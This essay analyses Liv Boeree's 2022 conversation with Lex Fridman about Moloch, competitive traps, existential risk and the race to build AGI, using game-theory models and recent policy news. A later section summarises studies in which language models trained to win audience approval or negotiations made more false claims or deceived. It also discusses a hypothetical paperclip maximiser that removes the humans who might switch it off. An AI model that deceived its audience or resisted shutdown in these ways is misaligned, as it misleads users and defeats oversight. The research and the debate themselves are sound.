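# Liv Boeree and Lex Fridman on Moloch, the AI race and existential risk

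## The conversation and what Boeree means by Moloch

Moloch is a name for competition in which each player's incentives lead all of them to a worse result. Liv Boeree, a British science communicator and former poker champion, took the name from a well-known blog post and has made films and podcasts about it for several years. In August 2022 she explained it to the podcaster Lex Fridman and said that it drives many existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. One potential example she gave was the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

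Boeree studied physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester before becoming a professional poker player. She won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet in 2017, and stopped playing professionally in 2019. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which has raised more than $14 million for charities. Fridman trained as a computer scientist, and his show features long, loosely structured interviews. *Liv Boeree*, episode 314 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, came out on 24 August 2022. It runs for more than three and a half hours and also covers dating, energy healing and aliens. The chapter on Moloch takes about 29 minutes, the one on existential risks 18 and the one on AI 10. The interview was friendly, and the two agreed on much.

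### The game theory behind it

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Professional poker players learn it for their work, as Boeree did. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree gave the example of two strangers playing rock, paper, scissors for all their money. If Fridman chooses at random, throwing each option a third of the time, then anything Boeree throws wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. She cannot do better than break even, so she may as well randomise too, and then neither can gain by switching. If she instead throws rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, paper wins 40 rounds in a hundred against her and loses 30, so Fridman should throw it more often. Equilibrium play protects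 against loss but does not win as much as possible from an opponent who makes mistakes.

Rock, paper, scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome can be bad for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides can lose. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five. Informing is the better choice whatever the other does, since it means freedom instead of one year, or five years instead of ten. So both inform, and both serve five years when they could have served one. That result is also a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither can do better by changing their own choice alone.

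Boeree told Fridman that the prisoner's dilemma is a Moloch system with two players. The version with many players is formally called a multipolar trap, a term she uses interchangeably with "Moloch".

### From a god to a blog post

Boeree traces the name to a Canaanite or Carthaginian cult of around 300 BC whose members sacrificed their own children to a god called Moloch in return for victory in war. She adds that nobody knows whether the cult existed. Moloch appears again in the 1927 film *Metropolis*, whose hero goes beneath a splendid city, finds a machine that kills the workers who keep it running, and sees it in a vision as Moloch. Allen Ginsberg made Moloch the villain of his poem "Howl", which Boeree places in the 1960s but which appeared in 1956. Many readers have interpreted Ginsberg's Moloch as capitalism.

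*Meditations on Moloch*, which Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014, brought the image into game theory. Boeree called it possibly her favourite piece of writing, and Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, counts it among this century's most influential texts for AI researchers. Alexander thinks capitalism is only part of what Ginsberg meant. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. To show that the answer can be "nobody", he imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. No dictator benefits from the arrangement, but it lasts because the others would kill whoever stopped first.

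His real-world cases range from arms races and sweatshops to cancer, and most of them follow one pattern. People competing for some goal get a chance to gain an advantage by giving up something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. In the purest version, rats on an island live well and make art until their population reaches the limit of the food supply. From then on, rats that forage instead of making art leave more survivors, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

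Alexander names four brakes that have so far kept people from the same end:

- Resources sometimes outrun population for a while.
- Bodies have limits, so an owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.
- Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, at least roughly.
- People coordinate, through laws, guilds, customs and friendships.

He argues that technology erodes the first three because machines need no sleep, their owners can copy them at will, and an economy of machines may not need human workers or customers. He has limited faith in the fourth, since governments compete too. His solution is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition permanently, though one with the wrong goal would make humanity's defeat final.

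The argument works best as a description of a limiting case. Under perfect competition, players will sacrifice anything for an advantage, and they end up like the rats. Most markets and professions are much less competitive than that, and Alexander partly concedes this. In his later examples, such as scientific publishing and the US Congress, people waste effort but do not sink to subsistence. He is less convincing when he treats monarchy as the one existing system that puts somebody outside all incentives, because a king depends on generals and officials and has to keep competing for their loyalty. Alexander himself ends up calling the choice between tyranny and failed coordination a hard trade-off.

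### Boeree's definition, with numbers

Boeree keeps the game theory but drops most of the cosmology. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she used "Moloch" to mean competition that creates negative externalities, which are harms to people other than the one making the choice. Her usual example is a stadium where everyone is sitting comfortably. A few people at the front stand up for a better view, those behind must stand to see at all, and soon everyone is standing. The noise makes it impossible to agree to sit down again, so everyone ends up with tired legs and hardly anyone sees better than before.

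The picture of the standing crowd is slightly inaccurate, because the people in the front row have nobody ahead of them. They lose nothing when everyone stands, and they may well benefit. Real races often include people in the same position.

Her other example comes from her own attempt to build a following on Instagram. Photographs she ran through a beauty filter, software that subtly reshapes the face, drew more likes than the originals. After seeing the filtered version, she stopped liking the original picture, and then her own unfiltered face. Other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too, but they kept using them because each assumed the others were doing the same.

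Suppose there are ten such influencers. Each one who posts filtered pictures gains 3 units of benefit from extra attention, but also lowers the self-regard of all ten, including their own, by 0.5 units each.

| Others using the filter | Result for one who abstains | Result for one who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

In every row, using the filter leaves an influencer 2.5 better off than abstaining. So all ten use it, and each ends at minus 2, when all could have stayed at zero. Anyone who quits alone drops further, to minus 4.5.

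Suppose the action gives its user a private benefit *b* and harms each of the *n* players, including the user, by *c*. An individual gains by taking it when *b* is greater than *c*. If everyone takes it, each ends with *b* − *nc*, which is a loss when *b* is smaller than *nc*. The trap therefore exists when *c* < *b* < *nc*, here 0.5 < 3 < 5. With only four influencers there would be no trap, because *nc* would be 2 and each would finish 1 ahead even with everyone filtering.

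For Boeree, at least, the filter trap was looser than the table suggests. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she mentioned that she eventually gained followers by speaking out against filters. She accepts that such traps vary in strength, and contrasts the influencer, who can take a stand, with a Cold War government that has ten warheads and faces a rival with a hundred.

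### Where the concept holds and where it stretches

Fridman asked Boeree whether Moloch is always negative. She said it is by definition, whereas "competition is neutral". She praises rival teams at CERN for racing to find the Higgs boson, and the Olympics for bringing the world together around a fixed number of medals. She told Clearer Thinking that whether competition is healthy depends on whether each player's rewards are aligned with the good of the whole. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that the Olympics also produce doping scandals, and she agreed. A contest can be healthy in its main event and still trap athletes into doping, depending on how likely cheats are to be caught and what they lose if they are.

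If Moloch is bad by definition, then "Moloch does harm" is not a finding, and showing that companies or countries compete is not enough to show that their competition is an example of Moloch. The private gain must also be real, and the shared harm must exceed it. Comparing the two requires a measure of the good of the whole, which Boeree admits is a job for moral philosophy. She also loosely calls any competition with good side effects "positive-sum", but that label does not settle whether the competition is good overall. In strict usage, a positive-sum game is one in which all can gain, and as her host on Hear This Idea observed, such a game can still have only bad equilibria.

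She attributes the problem to game theory and thinks people are by nature more cooperative than "Molochian", since early tribes punished members who took more than their share. Yet she also says that a few people selfish enough to move first often start the process, which makes character part of the explanation too. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, also focuses on selfishness. It argues that the essay seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that assuming they are 95% selfish rather than 100% makes a large difference.

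We can check this roughly with the influencers. Suppose each gives the others' losses a twentieth of the weight she gives her own. If she uses the filter, the other nine lose 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. She counts that as about 0.2, far less than her private gain of 2.5, so she still uses it. Among two hundred influencers, with the others each losing the same 0.5, she would count the harm as almost 5 and stop. In most large groups, though, the harm one person does to each of the others shrinks as the group grows, so a little kindness helps much more in some traps than in others.

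Boeree does not always keep to her own definition. She told Fridman that a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips because that is its only goal, would be the ultimate instance of Moloch. But a lone machine with no rivals is not in a multipolar trap. Like the influencers, it sacrifices everything else to one narrow measure, which is a different problem from a multipolar trap and has different remedies. Alexander had already blurred the two by calling the same machine "the ultimate trap".

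For the filters and the stadium, the name "Moloch" explains nothing that the economists' term "collective action problem" does not. The inequality explains both, and Boeree herself lists "tragedy of the commons", "coordination problem" and "arms race" as things the name covers. Alexander's essay adds that selection over time removes players who refuse the bargain, and that each new technology brings new bargains. Biologists and economists had that idea before him, but it goes beyond the one-off dilemma and is the part that matters most for a long race between companies.

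Boeree defends the name on practical grounds. She says that these forces have no agency and that there is no demon, but that people remember stories, and stories need a villain. The approach does seem to work on some readers. One commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that it had changed their view of the world by showing how much of what is wrong is "the fault of no one", though another came away confused. That lesson can also lead readers to overlook people who did have a choice. The table takes the benefit of 3 as given, whereas on Instagram somebody chose to put the filters in the app, and that person had more freedom to decide otherwise than an influencer competing for likes.

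## Why Boeree says competition drives existential risk

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree called Moloch "kind of the generator function" of existential risk. The phrase, which she took from the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, means one underlying process that produces many separate dangers. She did not claim that it produces all of them, since some, such as asteroid strikes, do not result from competition. Bioweapons do, because states have a reason to develop dangerous viruses even if they only want to defend themselves or threaten someone else. She was more tentative about AI, saying only that the race to AGI was "potentially" such a case.

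Boeree's claim rests on the idea that weapons keep getting more powerful while the planet stays the same size. She compared nuclear powers to poker players who use warheads as chips, where a single bet could break the table. She thinks that if people keep playing zero-sum games with such stakes, they will eventually go extinct. That follows if the risk never falls. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to 63% over a century and near certainty over several. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total over all future time is only about 18%. Rivals could therefore survive while still competing if they kept making the contest safer.

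### Biological risk came first

When Fridman asked which existential threat worried her most, Boeree named biological risk rather than AI, mainly because she thought people had a real chance of reducing it. She worried less about natural pandemics than about engineered pathogens, which could leak from a laboratory or reach someone malicious as the technology gets cheaper. As she recalled, a multi-trillion-dollar US budget had begun with $60 billion for pandemic preparedness and ended with $2 billion, just after a pandemic that cost trillions.

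Boeree spent the most time on a proposed project called Deep Vision. In her account, researchers would search caves and the Arctic for the most dangerous pathogens, bring samples back to laboratories, rank them by threat and publish their genomes online. Even high-security laboratories have leaked many times, she said, and a published genome is close to a set of building instructions. A dictator who could not make the virus could still falsely claim he had. Supporters hoped for a head start on vaccines. Boeree replied that scientists can now design an mRNA vaccine within days of finding a new pathogen, and that the slower trials would have to happen anyway. But early trials can begin before an outbreak if scientists already know the pathogen, which weakens her reply.

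Deep Vision also fits her theory poorly. She blamed it on the naivety of scientists who assume that everybody else means well. A funder who cancelled the project would not lose ground to a rival, so there is no multipolar trap. A terrorist who wants mass death is not caught in one either. States that build bioweapons because their enemies might fit the theory well, but they are only part of the risk that worried her most.

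She had another, more emotional reason for fearing AI less, which concerned what a disaster would leave behind rather than how likely it was. If machines wiped out humanity for some higher purpose, the universe would at least go on to do something interesting, whereas a pathogen that killed everything would end the story on Earth. She counted nuclear war among the less bad catastrophes for a similar reason, since life would probably continue and another civilisation might arise.

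### A ball on a hilltop

Fridman asked whether mutually assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack will bring a devastating reply, explains why there has been no nuclear war. Boeree agreed that it has helped and called it a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by firing first. But she compared it to a ball balanced on top of a hill, where a nudge makes it roll away rather than back. The definition of a Nash equilibrium covers only deliberate changes of strategy, not false alarms. A government that believes missiles are already on their way faces a different choice from the one that kept it peaceful.

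She recalled eleven or twelve such near misses. In one, as she remembered it, moonrise over Norway set off American radar alarms, and the Americans held back only because a Soviet leader happened to be at the United Nations in New York. In another, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Boeree said he ignored orders to fire, but his job was to pass warnings up the chain of command.

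Boeree admitted that nobody knows how close each incident came to war, and the overall risk depends heavily on that. If each of twelve incidents had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one would was 72%, compared with 11% if each had a 1% chance.

She also wondered whether the record is misleading because of an observer selection effect, since people can only look back on histories that left survivors. Her example was a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether a gun fires at someone. If every outcome happens in some branch of reality, that person only finds themselves in branches where the gun did not fire, however many times they repeat the experiment. Similarly, nobody could look back on a nuclear war that had killed everyone, so a peaceful past might be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Fridman suspected that people could take this logic too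 far. How much the effect matters depends on how deadly the war would be, and he expected some people to survive even a large one. If he is right, survivors would remember it, so the decades without one are evidence that the yearly risk has not been enormous.

### The argument about AI

Boeree told Fridman that the pursuit of AGI was fine ten years earlier, when DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, was the only company attempting it. Then others joined. Her argument has four steps:

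1. Several developers are competing to build AGI.
2. A developer that cuts back on safety can move faster.
3. The least careful developer is therefore more likely to get there first.
4. Governments that try to halt the work can stop only the good companies within the West's reach, which leaves the field to the rest.

Boeree concluded that the problem has no clean solution. In January 2024 she told the cardiologist Eric Topol on his podcast, Ground Truths, that slow, boring work such as safety checks and evaluations suffers in a race. She said even perfectly enlightened chief executives would face the same dilemma. Her argument assumes that aligning powerful AI, meaning making it do what is good for people, is not trivially easy. If it were, she said, more competition would be welcome because it would bring the benefits sooner.

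Boeree also gave Fridman what she called the strongest argument for the race to build AGI. A world full of multipolar traps seems to need a wise and benevolent mechanism that can coordinate everyone. AGI might be that mechanism, and perhaps humanity cannot survive without it. This argument closely resembles Alexander's solution in *Meditations on Moloch*.

The argument gives some support to building AGI eventually, but much less to racing. Suppose that all other existential risks add up to 0.2% a year and that a safe AGI would remove them. A year's delay then lowers the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile if the extra year of safety work cuts the chance of an AI disaster by more than that. Someone who wants to hurry has to believe either that the other risks are very large or that extra time would do almost nothing to make AI safer.

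### What a formal model adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

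When nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The team weighs the gain against the loss, and the two are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* is at least *en*. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with *μ* set at 2.

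| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

As Boeree's argument implies, more teams usually mean more danger, and less enmity between them always reduces it. The modellers were surprised to find that the danger is greater when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take chances with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

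The model does not support Boeree's third step, however. The most capable team wins in every version, and when teams know only their own capability, the more capable ones also choose more safety, so the winner is the most careful team in the race. The race is still dangerous because the winner is less careful than it would be without rivals. Shutting down the most reckless company would therefore help only if it took some pressure off the leader. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows teams down, so their results cannot confirm Boeree's second step.

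### When a race is a dilemma

Whether a lab does better by rushing depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. Imagine two labs. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*D* to each lab. If both are careful, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the races that do not end in disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both rush, they are again equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 30%. When both are careful, each lab's expected result is therefore half of 95, or 47.5, minus 5% of *D*. The table gives a lab's expected result in each situation.

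| *D* | Careful, rival careful | Rushes, rival careful | Careful, rival rushes | Rushes, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 64 | 16 | 35 |
| 150 | 40 | 34 | −14 | −10 |
| 250 | 35 | 14 | −34 | −40 |

At *D* = 0 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 35 when they could both have been careful and got 47.5. At *D* = 150 a lab does best by copying its rival, and being careful is worth choosing if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be careful. At *D* = 250 being careful is best even if the rival rushes. With these numbers, the dilemma ends at *D* = 110, and above 190 no lab has any reason to rush.

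Enmity in the Armstrong model measures the same thing as *D*, but on a reversed scale. Full enmity corresponds to *D* = 0, because the team considers disaster no worse than losing. An enmity of 0.4 corresponds to *D* = 150.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace used games like these to question whether AI is an arms race. In her ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that ends up with more of them takes 10 from the other. Building is always the better choice. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody who understands the game would build. If building brings only a 50% chance of destruction, a side that builds alone can expect to lose 1, while it loses nothing if both sides hold back. If the other side builds, a side can expect to lose 6 by building too and 10 by abstaining. As in the two-lab game at *D*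 = 150, each side should do what the other does.

Grace also built a model in which safety work by one lab partly protects its rival. She gave unaligned AGI a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and assumed the rival put all its effort into speed. The other lab's best choice was to put everything into safety, even though it would then have no chance of winning, because half the benefit of its work went to the rival, which would otherwise have had no safety. The result depends on numbers she says she made up, but it shows that a lab doesn't automatically have to race because its rival is racing.

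She also answers Boeree's fourth step. If China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China could propose that both slow down. Countries have also held back from valuable technologies without a treaty, and she cites human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. Those cases are encouraging but not very similar to the AI race, since few governments believed that the first country to clone a person would dominate the rest.

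*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) separates what people do from what is in their interest. Several cities may be hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, but that does not make it wise to own the biggest one.

The best reply to Grace is that developers disagree about the danger. Take a lab that accepts *D* = 250 but thinks every chance of disaster is a tenth of the figures above. By its own estimate, if its rival is careful, rushing is worth 73 and being careful 48.5. If its rival rushes, rushing is worth 41 and being careful about 15. The lab is back in a prisoner's dilemma and will rush. If a rival with *D* = 150 and the original probabilities sees this, it does best to rush too. Grace partly concedes the point. She says that holding back may make no sense against an opponent you know to be mistaken and racing anyway, though she would still try talking to them.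 If mistaken confidence drives the race, persuading one optimistic developer could help more than a treaty.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the opposing case without relying on such disagreement. It argues that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first, because the winner's advantage would be permanent and losing would be fatal. In the two-lab game, this makes defeat nearly as bad as disaster, which pushes *D* towards zero. The argument is sound if AGI would give its first owner lasting control, but it fails if a follower could catch up or bargain.

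Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the picture of China behind such fears. His Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, calls the US-China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article drawing on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the evidence. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but their companies have invested far less than American ones.

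This weakens the claim that rivals abroad would carry on if Western companies stopped. But the American companies are still racing each other, as Ó hÉigeartaigh affirms in his title, and that race was Boeree's main subject in 2022. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits.

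### Whether rivalry already cuts into safety

Governments provide the clearest recent evidence that rivalry weakens caution. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Transformer reports that his AI adviser David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same day, and complained that the order had held back American firms regardless of whether China would do the same. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the military to build AI into various systems and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

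Hegseth's order closely fits Boeree's second step, because he accepts less safety for more speed and gives a race as the reason. But officials set rules and buy systems, and a company can test its models for just as long under looser rules. Rivalry can also be a pretext. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm had money in AI companies, so it had reason to oppose the bill whether or not China was racing.

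Even a pretext can have real effects, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that month, which the policy researcher Samm Sacks attended, a Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how one government's belief in a race can make its rival less careful.

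## Fridman's optimism and Boeree's answers

Fridman accepted most of what Boeree said about Moloch but was more hopeful about where such competition leads. This difference first became clear when they discussed social media.

### Online conflict as slow deliberation

Boeree was making a film about how the media compete for attention. News outlets, platforms and influencers all earn more when people comment and share. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that anger makes people do this, while fear and disgust tend to make them turn away. She said studies support this but named none. She thought the result was a civil war in the United States fought with information, in which the extreme left and the extreme right no longer share a reality.

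Fridman asked whether political fighting might do some good in the long run. Parties in a democracy constantly attack each other's ideas, and he suggested that people may work out a better system through decades or even centuries of yelling. Boeree answered that the fighting now involves new weapons, such as networks of bots that pose as people, which malicious groups can run. She compared such tools to weapons of mass destruction.

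Novelty is a reason to doubt the comparison with earlier democracies, but it does not show that the outcome will be worse. Boeree's remark about separate realities is a better objection. Argument tends to improve ideas when each side hears the other's real case, which is difficult when a feed mainly shows people the angriest members of the other side. Fridman's timescale makes his suggestion almost impossible to test, since no amount of trouble in one decade would count against it.

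Fridman then offered to build an army of bots that would spread love. Boeree warned that well-meant schemes have side effects, and he admitted that the power would corrupt him, because he would want to get rid of people who annoyed him. They considered sharing control among many people instead. Boeree said that a single ruler can become a tyrant, but that people with nobody in charge struggle to coordinate, even in a pandemic, and are more exposed to Moloch.

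### Whether virality can do good

Boeree also said that virality, the rapid spread of posts from person to person, is Moloch. Fridman disagreed. He believes that most people would rather be good to each other than bad, and that engineers should therefore be able to build systems that spread posts which help people grow, including by challenging them. He admitted that these might be harder to build.

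Boeree agreed with him about people. She thinks very few want to do harm and most are just trying to win their own little game. She blamed the internet's reliance on advertising. Its pioneers wanted it to be free, so platforms sold advertising. Because platforms earn money each time they show somebody an ad, they profit from making people check their feeds constantly. She suggested subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same whether they visit once a month or 500 times.

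Subscriptions would weaken that incentive but not remove it, since people who rarely visit are more likely to cancel. If occasional visitors have a 60% chance of renewing each month and constant visitors 90%, an occasional visitor pays for 2.5 months on average and a constant visitor for 10. The platform earns four times as much from the constant visitor, which is far less than the 500-fold difference under advertising but still a reason to want their attention.

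Charging also shuts out people who cannot pay. Fridman made this case for advertising when he interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in June 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He called AdSense, Google's system for placing ads on websites, one of the greatest inventions in recent history because it helps give people free access to many services. Pichai said that YouTube now combines ads with subscriptions, and that offering subscriptions across Google's products would change what the company optimises for.

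### Models trained to win over an audience

Boeree wished that the founders of Facebook and Twitter had simulated what their algorithms would do to society. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a small simulation of this kind with language models. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played twenty customers, voters or users, each with a different life story, who commented on both versions and chose one.

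El and Zou trained each model on the versions the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against the original models on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The researchers had told the models to be truthful.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A model would win 50% of contests if training had made no difference. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment but described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories.

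| Task and model | Contests won | Messages with false claims, before and after | Change | Change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | −29% | −3% |
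| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | +189% | +77% |

Training made every model more popular, but in five of the six results it also made false claims more common, though nobody had asked for them. For example, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

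But false claims remained rare, and some of the increases are uncertain. Llama's misleading pitches rose from 23 in a thousand to 26, but the checker's count for the original model varied by more than that between runs. The checker also counted slips as small as reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though those figures come from different training methods.

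The experiment supports Boeree's view that a system can produce harm without malicious people. It also suggests that advertising is only part of the problem, because the simulation contained no advertisers. Sellers and candidates would still want an audience's approval on a platform funded by subscriptions. Fridman could point to Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

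El and Zou measured what a model gains from pleasing its audience, but not what everyone loses when all models do it, so they did not test a full multipolar trap. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to testing one. Its bargaining agents learned to deceive when researchers trained them only to maximise their own gains, and when two such agents bargained with each other, they lowered their combined welfare. But lying does not always help the liar. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents usually deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception, but those with explicit permission lied more without winning more.

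Fridman's hope for better design therefore remains reasonable, provided that someone changes what the system rewards. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) takes that approach, with reputation penalties that a marketplace operator could impose on agents. El and Zou encountered a simpler safeguard when OpenAI refused to let them train GPT-4o mini on election content, but they found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

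### Predictions of doom

When the conversation turned to AI, Boeree mentioned that some people doubt humanity can survive the next few decades without a wise mechanism to coordinate it. Fridman was suspicious, saying that people throughout history have predicted imminent doom and seem to enjoy it. He compared this to the appeal of conspiracy theories, which let believers feel important because they think they have worked out some deep truth.

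People's motives for predicting doom are poor evidence of whether it is coming. If they enjoy predicting it, they will do so whether or not the danger is real, so a prediction alone is weak evidence, but the reasons they give still need an answer. People also have motives for dismissing danger, such as comfort and money.

The record of failed predictions is stronger evidence, but only about dangers that have existed for a long time. If a disaster has a yearly probability *r*, the chance of avoiding it for *N* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *r* is 3/*N*. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the yearly risk of extinction from old hazards such as asteroids is probably below 0.001%. For nuclear war, the 77 years between 1945 and the interview only make a yearly risk above about 4% unlikely, and for AGI there is no record yet. The observer selection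 effect that Boeree had raised further weakens these limits for any disaster that would leave nobody alive.

Boeree granted that talk of doom could be self-fulfilling, and she wondered whether their own conversation was doing more good than harm. But she thought people were right to worry, because the probability of catastrophe had risen and things had gone badly since about 2010, though she gave no figures. Talk of a rival's lead can backfire, as it may have between Washington and Beijing, but a warning that the technology itself is dangerous gives both sides a reason to be careful.

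### Life after a nuclear war

Fridman also drew hope from how people recover from tragedy. He said that life goes on after someone loses the people they love, and that, depending on the kind of war, it would go on even after a nuclear war that killed much of the population and left the rest to suffer through a nuclear winter.

He may well be right that some people would survive a nuclear war, but we can't infer much from that about other dangers. A nuclear war stops when the warheads run out, whereas a pathogen can keep spreading among survivors and a hostile AI could prevent them from rebuilding. A catastrophe that leaves survivors can still be existential, since they might never recover. The comparison with grief fails for extinction because life goes on after a death only for the people left behind, and extinction would leave no one.

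Earlier in the interview, Fridman had called a third world war this century entirely possible and described the fighting in Ukraine as a kind of dress rehearsal for it.

### A universe of paperclips

The paperclip maximiser, which Boeree had called the ultimate instance of Moloch, is a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine could kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use and because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Boeree described it spreading between planets and stars and turning every atom it can reach into paperclips. She added that the example has little practical bearing on AI safety and is mainly fun to play with.

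Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so becoming more intelligent does not by itself give a machine better goals. Boeree made a related point in different terms, saying that people hope a superintelligent machine would be wise enough to know the right goals, but that intelligence and wisdom do not necessarily go together.

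Boeree's word "wisdom" can blur the difference between knowing what is good and wanting it. An AI might understand human values perfectly and use that knowledge only to get people out of its way. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible; how likely it is depends on how developers build and train their systems. Boeree wanted a guarantee that intelligence and wisdom would come together.

Fridman doubted that even a universe of paperclips would be dead. He argued that production on that scale would require a theory of everything, and that the parts of the system would interact in such complicated ways that little societies might emerge on top of it. He added that the universe follows simple, rather dumb laws and yet produced life and intelligence. Boeree called this "pathological optimism". She asked whether anything could emerge from the heat death of the universe, when everything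 would be cold and evenly mixed. Fridman replied that an intelligent system would find a way into other universes or create new big bangs. Boeree said it would then turn those universes into paperclips too.

The analogy with physics fails because a maximiser, unlike gravity, would have a reason to stop life from forming. Any society growing among its machines would use matter and energy that could go into making paperclips. A machine clever enough to travel between stars would presumably notice the society and clear it away, unless the society helped production. Fridman's case is stronger for the maximiser itself, which would need complex science and planning for as long as it had matter left to convert.

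Near the end of the interview, Boeree suggested that the goal of everything might be a universe that takes the longest possible computer code to describe. A universe tiled with paperclips would need very little code. But random noise would need the most, because it has no patterns to shorten the description. Her earlier account of beauty as a fine line between order and chaos better captures what the paperclips would destroy.

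Fridman himself said that the paperclip maximiser would destroy humans in the process, so emergence would not save anyone even if he were right about it. He was also partly joking, and proposed, "How about we build the paperclip maximizer and find out."

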